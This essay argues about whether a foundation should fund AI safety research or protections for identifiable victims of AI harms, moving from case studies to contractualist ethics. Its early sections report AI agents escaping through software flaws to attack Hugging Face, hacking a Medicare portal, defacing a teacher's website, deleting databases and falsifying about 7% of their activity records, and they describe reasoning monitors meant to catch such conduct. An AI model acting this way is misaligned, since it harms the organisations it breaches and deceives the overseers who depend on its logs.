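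The attack did Hugging Face's users little harm. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests. The company advised users to replace their access keys, which may have protected some of them from later theft, but it gave that advice weeks before Greenblatt and his colleagues published anything.

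Businesses that use Artifactory, the software through which the agents got out, also benefit, because they are safer once they install the new version. Its maker credits OpenAI in the release notes with finding eight security flaws (Willison, 2026). But OpenAI's own testing and the attack revealed those flaws, so Redwood's donors can't claim the credit.

The evidence that OpenAI benefits is stronger. In its technical report, OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis. It has also changed how it runs tests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the resulting cost and delay as significant. The changes include wider use of software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had already used the incident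 to improve the software, which made this an easier test than a real one.

Monitoring of this kind is a product of frontier safety research, so it is the best evidence in this case that the research can prevent harm. It is weak evidence for Redwood's investigation in particular, since the investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs and OpenAI has not identified any change it made because of their work.

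The public got an account written by the investigators rather than by OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators could say whether any important omission remained unexplained. They also differed with OpenAI on why the agents attacked. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's software would score the exercises. OpenAI also discusses the scoring, but puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online. The investigators checked activity records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. That finding is useful to any company that relies on such records to supervise its agents.

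No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. European law requires reports on some serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days in the worst cases, according to Fortune (2026). But those reports go to officials. Without outside investigators, the public would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI and Hugging Face for information. METR might still have investigated without Redwood, so Redwood's donors can claim credit for at most part of the benefit.

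They can't claim the report started the push for new laws. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account of safety funders' influence, dates two bills in Congress to 23 July, before the report came out on 26 August. The report may have helped the bills' supporters later, but nobody has shown that it changed a vote.

Nobody has documented a gain to later generations either. For them to benefit, another developer would have to act on the findings, the fix would have to remain useful as AI changed, and it would have to prevent a catastrophe that nothing else would have stopped. If we invent chances of 50%, 10% and 0.1% for these steps, the combined chance is 1 in 20,000. Raising either of the last two tenfold would raise the combined chance tenfold.

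### The Medicare portal and other known victims

Frontier systems can have identifiable victims without causing a catastrophe. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

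The victim in this case was Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. Staff found the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

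The agency rated the impact as low, and neither it nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had read any patient's records. The breach mainly affected staff who had to deal with it and researchers who could no longer use the portal. By comparison, a cyberattack on the Australian electronic prescription service MediSecure, disclosed in 2024, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

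Other victims were individuals. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made almost 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry website, where they left links for one another. The agents also exposed someone's private access key in a publicly readable log. According to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), developers have reported that the model deleted files and whole databases. That entry is a machine-written summary of news coverage, so it is a reason to look for victims but can't establish how many there are.

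OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records of its agents' activity. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search costs over $500,000 a day and has let OpenAI warn more than 100 organisations worldwide. At that rate, 30 days would cost $15 million, or up to $150,000 per organisation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. This safety work therefore has named beneficiaries, and there is good evidence that they would not have been warned without it.

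OpenAI caused the problem and is already paying to investigate it, so a grant from the foundation for the search would mostly save OpenAI money.

Services Australia also has more ordinary problems that money could fix. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the agency's privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25. Auditors found that it processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches on time over six years. Faster warnings would help people whose details leaked, and the agency could find many of their names in its own files. For Australians worried about their medical privacy, clearing that backlog would probably do more than another investigation of the Medicare portal.

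### What the companies gain

At Hugging Face, OpenAI received three experts' work without paying them a fee, though it was willing to pay for some outside help and hired the security company CrowdStrike. Charity still had a reason to cover some of the cost. The public would have had less reason to trust Greenblatt if OpenAI had paid him, so the donation bought independence that OpenAI could not have bought for itself.

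Safety research can also make a product better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Safety was one of their reasons, because it is hard to write down exactly what people want from a machine. In 2022 OpenAI used the approach to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of an earlier model with 175 billion. OpenAI later used similar training for ChatGPT.

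The same thing may be happening again. Since the break-in, OpenAI has been training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It is already putting much of its new alignment work into its next models. A developer who has lost a database would pay for an agent that stops when it should, and OpenAI would profit from selling it.

Users can still benefit from research that a company profits from, but the profit makes the fifth step harder to pass. A company has good reason to fund research that will sell its products, so a grant for that research may change nothing except who pays. Some researchers also worry that more reliable models attract more customers and investment, which speeds up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. For both reasons, research that only makes a model more pleasant to use is a poor choice for the foundation. Because a company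 in a hurry may prefer not to know whether its models behave differently when nobody is testing them, research on that question is a better choice.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, argue that safety research benefits AI companies commercially in another way, by letting them look responsible while avoiding accountability for harms they cause now. Their argument doesn't fit the Australian case well. OpenAI's safety work did not spare it a parliamentary inquiry, and much of the inquiry's material came from the company's own disclosure. The argument would be stronger against companies that advertise safety research and disclose nothing.

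A report that embarrasses OpenAI could also benefit Anthropic by sending it customers. The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, and they had no stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Any profit on the stake would go to the couple's charitable giving, which includes grants to AI safety groups.

Near-term protections can subsidise companies in the same way. If a charity pays for an audit that removes bias from hiring software, rejected applicants benefit, and so does the software's vendor, which can now sell it to cautious employers.

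### Action against sexual deepfakes

Nobody knows how many people have been victims of AI-generated sexual images, partly because some victims never find out. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% reported being victims. If that figure is even roughly right, there are millions of victims.

South Korea has one of the best-documented services for victims of sexual deepfakes. A government-funded centre finds sexual images online, asks websites to delete them and offers victims counselling and legal support. According to the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family, the centre helped 10,305 victims of all kinds of digital sex crime in 2024. It recorded 1,384 cases of fabricated or edited images that year, up from 423 in 2023.

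The money pays the centre's staff to ask websites to delete the pictures, and the websites either comply or ignore the request. When they comply, the victim benefits within days or weeks. She could have written to the websites herself, so part of the benefit is that the centre works faster, keeps asking and spares her from searching for the pictures. The benefit may not last, because anyone who saved a copy can post it again.

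Even a good service reaches few of the people it is meant for. If only one in a thousand of South Korea's roughly 44 million adults were victims in a year, 1,384 cases would be about 3% of the 44,000 victims. The people the service misses probably include many of the worst-off, such as a girl who is afraid to tell her parents or a migrant who doesn't know the centre exists.

The cost per victim is hard to calculate because agencies rarely separate spending on deepfakes from spending on their other work. Australia's online safety regulator has had basic funding of about A$42.5 million a year since 2023, which covers its work on the bullying of children and terrorist material as well as sexual images. Dividing the whole budget by the number of deepfake victims would far overstate the cost of helping each one.

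In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty. Such penalties go to the government, so the women in the pictures received none of the money.

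The main beneficiaries are the people who would have appeared in the next pictures, though neither they nor the city attorney will ever know who was spared. Their number depends on how many of the sites' users gave up rather than moving to another site. It also depends on where the potential victims live. Closing a site altogether protects women in Nairobi as much as women in San Francisco, but blocking it only in California does nothing for a woman in Nairobi whose classmate can still open it.

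### Redress for wrongful benefit decisions

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how much harm people can suffer when redress comes late. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It ordered many of them to repay all the childcare support they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small error. Families lost homes and jobs. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

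Software was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a system, in use from 2013, that learned from past cases which applications to flag as risky. The system treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But officials decided what to do with the flagged files, and a harsh reading of the law made small errors ruinous. Some parents got into trouble before the system existed. A funder counting the victims of AI should therefore not include everyone the tax authority wronged.

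The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and added help with debts, payments to children and compensation for larger losses. About 68,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by early 2024 the authorities had accepted more than 30,000 as victims. By then the budget had passed €5 billion. The minimum payment for 30,000 parents comes to €900 million, less than a fifth of that. The rest has to cover the other help, parents accepted later, and the officials who review the files.

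For these parents the gain is large and certain, but for many it came years too late. A payment in 2022 can't give back the years since someone lost a house in 2014. Redress went mainly to parents who applied, and those who had moved abroad, thrown away their papers or stopped trusting the authorities were less likely to apply.

In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used information about nationality. The fine moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another. It may have made other agencies more careful, but it did not reduce the parents' debts.

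No foundation would pay the €5 billion itself, so its spending has to help people by getting others to act. Parents' lawyers, journalists and two persistent members of parliament exposed the Dutch affair, at a tiny fraction of what the government later spent on compensation. The legal challenge to Australia's robodebt scheme is an even clearer example. The scheme, which Services Australia also ran in its later years, decided that people on benefits owed money by using a crude automatic calculation that hardly counts as AI. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, brought a case for one woman, Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A federal judge later found that the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and the government agreed to refund or cancel the debts.

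That is a very large return on one lawsuit, although Victoria Legal Aid doesn't deserve all the credit. Private lawyers had just filed a class action against the same scheme, so it might have ended anyway, perhaps some months later. A donor who funds legal aid also can't count on another case like Amato's, because most cases help only the client.

Winning did not settle the matter. According to IDM's account of the Services Australia audit, the agency has still not fully carried out the robodebt inquiry's recommendations on data matching, the comparison of records from different agencies. Carrying them out would help people who have not yet applied for benefits.

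### Which beneficiaries have names?

Whether beneficiaries can be identified in advance depends more on whether the money pays for redress or prevention than on whether it funds near-term protections or safety research. Amato was known before her lawyers spent anything. Nobody could have identified beforehand the women whom San Francisco's lawsuit protected, or the parents whom an honest audit of the Dutch system in 2013 would have spared. Defenders of near-term protections often say that their beneficiaries are identifiable and those of safety research are not, but these two examples are also near-term protections.

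Most safety research is preventive, so most of the people it is meant to help are unidentified. Some beneficiaries can be named, such as Services Australia and the teacher, but their gains are small. If safety research is worth tens of millions of dollars, almost all of that value must come from reducing the risk to people no one can identify. Near-term protections can both help identified people and reduce the risk to unidentified ones, sometimes through the same lawsuit.

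| Case | Who gains | Size of gain | How certain | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | Expert analysis without a fee | Documented, but nobody has measured its value | August 2026 |
| | Hugging Face and its users | Little: the company had already made its repairs | Well documented | July 2026 |
| | The public and other developers | An independent account of the attack | Documented; effect on laws and practice unknown | From August 2026 |
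| | Later generations | Enormous if it helps prevent a catastrophe, otherwise nothing | Speculative | Decades away or more |
| OpenAI's search of its records | More than 100 organisations, including Services Australia | A warning about each incident; low impact in the Medicare case | Documented | From September 2026 for Services Australia |
| South Korea's support centre | People in 1,384 recorded cases of fabricated or edited images | Deleted pictures, counselling and legal help | Documented, though copies can return | 2024 |
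| San Francisco's lawsuit | People whose pictures the sites would have used | Unknown | Likely, but users can move to other sites | From 2024 |
| Dutch redress | More than 30,000 parents, and their children | At least €30,000 for each parent | Documented | Often years after the harm |
| Amato's case against robodebt | About 433,000 people | A share in the refund or cancellation of A$1.76 billion | Refunds documented; the case's own share uncertain | From November 2019 |

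## Why should anyone demand that the beneficiaries be named?

Suppose the foundation turns down the legal-aid service and funds the deception team. A man who has lost his disability benefit to a faulty automated decision asks who got the money instead of him, and "people in general" does not satisfy him. His question could express any of three demands:

- The naming demand: the foundation must point to the individuals its money will help.
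- The description demand: it must describe a group of people and say what each member stands to gain.
- The justification demand: it must be able to give everyone who loses by its choice a reason which that person could not reasonably reject.

A grant can meet one of these demands and fail another. Victoria Legal Aid's case for Deanna Amato had a named beneficiary. San Francisco's lawsuit against the fake-nude websites had beneficiaries who could only be described, and only in part, because the city attorney could not say how many women it would protect. Neither fact settles whether the spending can be justified, which depends on what other people lose when the money goes elsewhere.

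The demand to name beneficiaries fits corrective justice, the part of law and ethics in which whoever harms a person owes repair to that person. Sending money to other families would not have settled the Dutch tax authority's debt to the parents it ruined. But under corrective justice, the man has a claim on the agency that stopped his benefit, not on the foundation, which has harmed nobody.

The demand for named beneficiaries may also come from the thought that wrongs have victims. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) opens with routine examples, such as feeding you contaminated meat or ignoring your SOS, in which there is someone the agent wrongs. But the agent need not know who that person is. A butcher who sells a contaminated batch wrongs whoever eats it, including customers he never meets.

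Utilitarians have reason to demand a description of the beneficiaries, because they cannot calculate the total benefit without the number of people, the size of each gain and its probability. Beyond that, it doesn't matter to them who the people are. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) also relies on descriptions. Rawls identifies "the least advantaged" by their income and social position, so a minister could apply his test without knowing any of them individually.

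The justification demand comes from contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). This demand has the most philosophical work behind it, and that work starts from a worry about adding up different people's gains and losses.

### The case against adding people up

It is sensible to accept pain at the dentist today for healthier teeth next year because the same person has the pain and the teeth. Rawls argued that utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole society, as if everybody's gains and losses fell to one very large person, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons, which philosophers call the separateness of persons. If one person loses a benefit so that other people will be safer, their safety does not compensate that person for the loss. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes a stricter version from C. S.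 Lewis, who wrote that when two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, nobody in the room has a toothache of 2x.

A utilitarian can accept that people are separate, and that no one suffers the total of their harms, and still add those harms together. Two toothaches can be worse than one even if no one suffers both, provided the second is as bad for the person who has it as the first is for the other. Showing that the total should not count therefore takes a further argument beyond the separateness of persons.

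John Taurek gave a reason in 1977, using a case that Moreno (2022) retells in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* Six people will die without a drug. Five of them need only a fifth of the supply each, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek asked for whom that would be better. It is better for each of the five and worse for David, and there is no further person for whom five survivors are better than one. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance.

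Taurek's view implies that tossing a coin would still be right if the choice were between David and five million people, and few philosophers accept that. But asking who benefits is still useful when a funder claims that a grant is "better for humanity", because the claim can be true only if particular people, known or unknown, are better off.

Under Scanlon's less demanding theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, explains two limits on such objections. People may object only to what a principle does to their own well-being, claims or status, and they must compare their burden with those other people would bear under the alternatives. Five people with modest objections therefore cannot pool them into one large objection.

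Scanlon's best-known example involves Jones, a technician who has touched exposed wires during the World Cup final and is getting very painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the worldwide broadcast for ten minutes. The annoyance of enough viewers might add up to more than his pain, but no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so Scanlon would free him.

Scanlon also wanted to avoid Taurek's proposal to toss a coin when a rescuer can save either one person or two others. The second of the two can object that the rescuer would have done the same if she had not been there. The number of people on each side can therefore break a tie between equally strong claims. Rüger notes that other philosophers dispute this argument, though he accepts its conclusion.

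### When can weaker claims outweigh a stronger one?

Full aggregation adds up everyone's claims, however small. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, tests it with a driverless train that will kill an unconscious man on the track unless a bystander stops it, which would make all the passengers late. If there are enough passengers, full aggregation implies that the bystander should let the man die.

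A theory with no aggregation requires us to compare claims one pair at a time and satisfy the strongest. We would save the man on the track, but we would also save one person from death rather than save ten others, or even ten thousand, from quadriplegia.

Partial aggregation lets weaker claims add up only if each is strong enough relative to the strongest claim against it. Curran calls such claims relevant. Quadriplegia is relevant to death but a late arrival is not, so someone who accepts partial aggregation would stop the train and could also save the ten.

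Rethink Priorities suggests how Scanlon's tie-breaker could lead to partial aggregation. Suppose a rescuer can save either Nora from death or some other people from permanent paraplegia. If only one person faces paraplegia, the rescuer should save Nora. If a second joins, she can complain if her presence makes no difference, so the rescuer should move a little toward saving the group, perhaps by holding a lottery weighted in Nora's favour. Once enough people have joined, saving the group is supposed to become the only acceptable choice. But if each newcomer moves the rescuer only half as far as the one before, the rescuer might never reach that point, however many people join.

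Nobody has a precise way to separate relevant claims from irrelevant ones either. A deepfake victim's months of harassment are probably relevant to another person's eviction, and bank customers' irritation at having to confirm a transfer is not. It is much harder to say whether one person's lost job is relevant to another's lost home.

### Judging a risk before and after the outcome

Curran's bystander knows what will happen to everyone, but funders seldom do. Suppose a donor must choose between saving one person who will otherwise certainly die and removing a 1-in-500 risk of death from each of 1,000 others. The second option prevents two deaths on average (1,000 ÷ 500).

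On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim depends on their chances before the outcome is known. Each of the thousand has a claim only 1/500 as strong as that of the person facing certain death. If adding claims together is not allowed, the donor should save that one person.

The ex post view is based on the losses people would have in each possible outcome. Curran explains how it differs from the ex ante view through the labels we use for people. "Person 412 on the list" refers to the same individual whatever happens, but "the worst-off person if the donor does nothing" could turn out to be anyone on the list. On the ex post view, we consider people's claims under the second kind of label and discount each claim by how unlikely the loss is.

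Suppose the thousand risks are independent. The chance that at least one person dies is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.86. The chance of at least two deaths is 0.59, and of at least three 0.32. These probabilities are the strengths of the claims held by the first, second and third victims, whoever they turn out to be, and the same holds for each further victim. All thousand claims add up to 2. If we count a claim as relevant when it is at least half as strong as the strongest, only the first two are relevant. Together they come to 1.45, which outweighs the single certain death.

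Now suppose the thousand all work in one building that has a 1-in-500 chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside. The average is still two deaths, but there is a 99.8% chance that nobody dies, and each of the thousand claims has a strength of 0.002.

| View | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Protect the thousand | Protect the thousand |
| Partial aggregation, ex ante | Save the one | Save the one |
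| Partial aggregation, ex post | Protect the thousand | Save the one |
| No aggregation, ex ante | Save the one | Save the one |
| No aggregation, ex post | Save the one | Save the one |

Some ex post theorists do not discount a harm for being unlikely. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, works with a version in which a possible death counts as much as a certain one. A victim among the thousand then has as strong a claim as the one person, and numbers can break the tie in favour of the thousand, even for the building.

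The philosopher Tomi Francis rejects the usual partial-aggregation verdict about shared risks, arguing that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a very large group rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few people. The disagreement matters for AI because an AI catastrophe would harm many people at once, while fraud harms its victims separately. Curran uses these distinctions to challenge grants for AI research.

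### Why a single victim attracts money

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public will send many small donations for a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. But hardly anyone offers to pay when told that, without a new tax, hospitals will get slightly worse and a few more patients will die. The girl is an identified person, while the patients are statistical persons.

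Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested the idea in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). Participants who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of Rokia's story.

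Rokia had a face, a name and a story, and any of these could have led people to give more. In an earlier experiment, published in 2003, Small and Loewenstein removed all three. Participants could give money to another participant who had lost theirs, and knew that person only by a number. They gave more when the number was drawn before they decided how much to give than when it was drawn afterwards.

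Jenni and Loewenstein compared several explanations in 1997, and their results supported one, the share of an endangered group that the help would save. Saving the girl saves her whole group, while preventing two deaths among a thousand workers saves 0.2% of theirs.

Later work has made the effect look much smaller. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. That would account for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was stronger when people saw a photograph of a single poor child. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the Rokia study online with about 1,000 people and found no sign of the effect. Anyone who dismisses concern for present victims of AI as a quirk of sympathy is therefore relying on an effect that may be tiny.

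Even if the effect were large, a funder could not decide what to do from it alone. People may give more to Rokia because she is pretty, or because her trouble is certain and severe, and only the second would be a good reason.

### Is there a moral reason to favour identified people?

Cohen, Daniels and Eyal's collection *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015) brought together philosophers and researchers from other fields to discuss this question, with HIV as one practical case. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler had argued in 2009 that because all lives have equal worth, there is no sound moral basis for favouring identified patients who need antiretroviral drugs if prevention would save more people. Johann Frick's chapter, *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, challenges this argument. It also concludes that early treatment, which makes patients less likely to infect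 others, does not remove the ethical choice between treating and preventing. Similarly, a lawsuit can compensate one client and deter other lenders, but a funder may still have to choose between the case that helps its client most and the one that deters most.

Rüger sets out Frick's main argument through a mining accident. A different Jones is stuck in a mineshaft and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick reasons in four steps:

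1. If the choice were between saving Jones from certain death and cutting one man's risk from 3% to 1%, Jones would have the stronger claim.
2. Each of the 100 workers is in the same position as that one man.
3. Nobody may add their claims together.
4. So Jones has the strongest claim, and we should rescue him, although safety work would save two lives on average.

Jones's claim is strong because his death is certain, and it would be just as strong if the rescuers could hear a man knocking but had no idea who he was. Rüger similarly says that the argument favours an identified person only when, and because, that person has the stronger claim. Frick's reasoning therefore supports helping people in near-certain danger, but doesn't by itself support the demand that beneficiaries be named.

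Frick also defends the ex ante view with a vaccine example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, which makes the first vaccine worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Any parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second. Frick concludes that we can justify it to every parent, even though about 1,000 children will die. A strict ex post theorist would choose the first vaccine to avoid those deaths, even though it leaves a million children with a paralysed leg.

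Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, sides with Frick in defending the same kind of choice. He argues that if it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and dealing with a group is often just dealing with many individuals, then we should do what is best in expectation for everybody. But his argument applies only where one option is best for everybody, and no option is best for both Jones and the other miners. It can't show that Jones should come first, and it can't settle a dispute between the man who lost his benefit and the people deception research might protect.

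#### Rüger's objections

Frick rejects a third vaccine, which works for every child except 1,000 whom doctors can already identify by their genes. Rüger then supposes that the doctors have tested every child but a computer failure has erased the names. The same 1,000 children will die, but each child now has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, so Frick's view permits the vaccine.

In Rüger's other, starker case, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will permanently disfigure the people inside and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62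 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference. Adding more people to the group facing disfigurement also makes the killing look better, which is the kind of reasoning contractualists had hoped to avoid.

These cases suggest that the ex ante view could reward institutions for not finding out whom they will harm. An agency may know that its software will wrongly accuse 1,000 of a million claimants, without having checked which ones. On the ex ante view, its ignorance turns 1,000 strong complaints into a million tiny ones. Frick gives a partial answer when he discusses a vaccine whose victims an expensive test could identify. He thinks we may skip the test if we have already spent as much on information as anyone could fairly expect.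 By that standard, an agency that could identify the 1,000 claimants with a cheap audit has no excuse for not doing it.

Otsuka's *Risking life and limb*, another chapter in the 2015 collection, takes the ex post side. Curran cites him for the idea that what matters is the chance that someone will be harmed, rather than the chance that any particular person will be. On that approach, the opaque glass changes nothing, because somebody will certainly die if the villain shoots at the weak box.

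#### People known to exist

Zameska gives contractualists a different reason to favour some people over others. Imagine you must either take one shot at a person in front of you, using a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Both options carry the same risk of killing one person. Zameska would destroy the box. If you shoot instead and the box is empty, you have endangered a real person for nobody's sake, and you cannot justify that to them.

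The argument seems to prove too much. If the box has a one-in-six chance of holding 100 people, destroying it would kill about 17 people on average, while firing the gun would kill 0.17. Zameska's principle still appears to require destroying the box. Zameska replies that every contractualist who refuses to add up claims has this kind of problem.

We can know that people exist without knowing who they are. Next year's victims of cloned-voice scams are alive now, although nobody can identify them, so Zameska's principle is no reason to give them lower priority than a named client. The principle counts against the claims of people who may never exist, which raise other difficulties.

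#### Frick's own limit

Frick, the leading defender of helping Jones first, admits that his theory goes too far in a larger mine. With 1,000 other workers, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 deaths on average. Frick thinks that at some number of expected deaths, perhaps higher or lower than 20, we should let Jones die, but he offers no rule for finding that number. He would justify letting Jones die by adding a separate concern for the total loss of life. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could repair their own theory in the same way, for instance by pointing to the million paralysed legs.

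### What would each demand forbid?

Taken literally, a demand to name the beneficiaries would rule out most public health and safety work. Nobody running a measles campaign can name the children who would otherwise have caught the disease. The same goes for fire codes, food inspections and speed limits. Often nobody can identify the beneficiaries afterwards either, because nobody knows which fires a building would have had with different wiring.

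Anyone who rejects safety research because no one can name its beneficiaries must, for the same reason, reject preventive AI protections such as audits of hiring software and rules against cloned voices. That would leave mainly redress for people who have already been harmed.

The justification demand can become just as destructive if losers may object to a possible death as though it were certain. A pedestrian could then veto the ambulance service because ambulances sometimes kill pedestrians. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the alternatives to aggregation either amount to aggregation under another name or work only in a few odd cases. She writes that they "would rule out all action" if extended to ordinary activities that carry some risk. Frick avoids this by taking the ex ante view, but that view faces the problem of Rüger's hostage. Holm (2018),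 in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, notes that several authors regard the choice between the two views as a dilemma for contractualists.

A hypothetical bank illustrates the weaker demands. It has a million customers, and every year scammers using cloned voices steal $8,000 from each of 500 of them. A rule requiring the bank to call customers back before large transfers would stop half of these thefts. No regulator could name the 250 people who would keep their money, but each customer's yearly risk would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, an average saving of $2 a year. The rule meets the description demand, and probably the justification demand too, because every customer gets the same protection in return for an occasional delay.

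The difficulty comes when the rule competes for money. Suppose $1 million could either pay for a year of enforcement or let the legal-aid service win back $7,000 each for 140 people.

- Full aggregation favours the bank rule, which saves $2 million against $980,000 for legal aid.
- The ex ante view without aggregation favours legal aid, because each client gains $7,000 and each bank customer gains $2.
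- The ex post view with partial aggregation favours the bank rule. It is practically certain that some customers will lose $8,000, and roughly 250 such losses outweigh 140 slightly smaller ones.

Both options are near-term protections, so the argument over named victims also divides supporters of those protections. People in public health have had the same argument for decades. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a conflict, named after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many of these cases, but thinks it may be impossible to make the theory match our intuitions in all of them.

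The remaining case for demanding a description of the beneficiaries is mostly about evidence. A funder can fairly ask the deception team whose risk would fall, by how much, and through which company's or regulator's decisions. If the team has no answer, the funder can't tell whether the benefit is large or zero. But how well beneficiaries can be described is a poor guide to who deserves help. Women who never discover that they appear in deepfakes are hard to count, and a funder who insists on exact figures will keep choosing people who are already on record.

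The justification demand requires more than figures. *So severe and close restraint* reports a common complaint that cost-benefit analysis permits sacrificing some people's interests for the greater benefit of others, and so cannot be justifiable to everyone affected. On Scanlon's view, the foundation cannot justify its decision to the man who lost his benefit just by telling him that the other option had a higher total. It could tell him that someone else stood to lose more, or that many people each stood to lose about as much.

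Equal chances may not be a good enough reason to give the losers either. In *Good Reasons for Losers*, Spiekermann argues that we should also be able to tell people who lose in a lottery or a risky social decision, truthfully, that the result could easily have gone the other way. The foundation could say this to the loser after drawing lots between two equally good applicants, but not to someone whose kind of case loses every year because another cause always has a higher expected total benefit.

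The demand also continues after the decision. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should get compensation. If people could ask only for good prospects beforehand, a claimant whom a generally reliable system wrongly accused of fraud would have no complaint. Most people would say that the agency still owes her money. By then the agency knows who she is, and it cannot settle what it owes her by paying somebody else.

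## Can people who do not yet exist have a claim on present money?

The woman whom the agency wrongly accused can ask it for her money, but someone who will be born in 2300 can't ask the foundation for anything, and nobody can find out that person's name. The philosopher Annette Baier thought future people could have rights despite this. As quoted on the podcast *The Minefield*, she held that the only special feature of our moral tie to them is "the inferiority of our knowledge about them".

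Baier's view applies to Parfit's example of a lazy technician whose negligence with nuclear waste injures people born long after his death. But a right not to be injured is a much more modest claim than strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should usually determine where a donor's uncommitted money goes.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, ask how a society should spend money that it could put toward any cause. They argue in four steps:

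1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Some things we can do now would change the far future (roughly, everything more than 100 years away) in ways that last.
3. Per dollar, the expected benefit of doing them is many times greater than the best we can do for the near future.
4. When so much is at stake and the sacrifice is fairly small, we ought to choose one of the best options.

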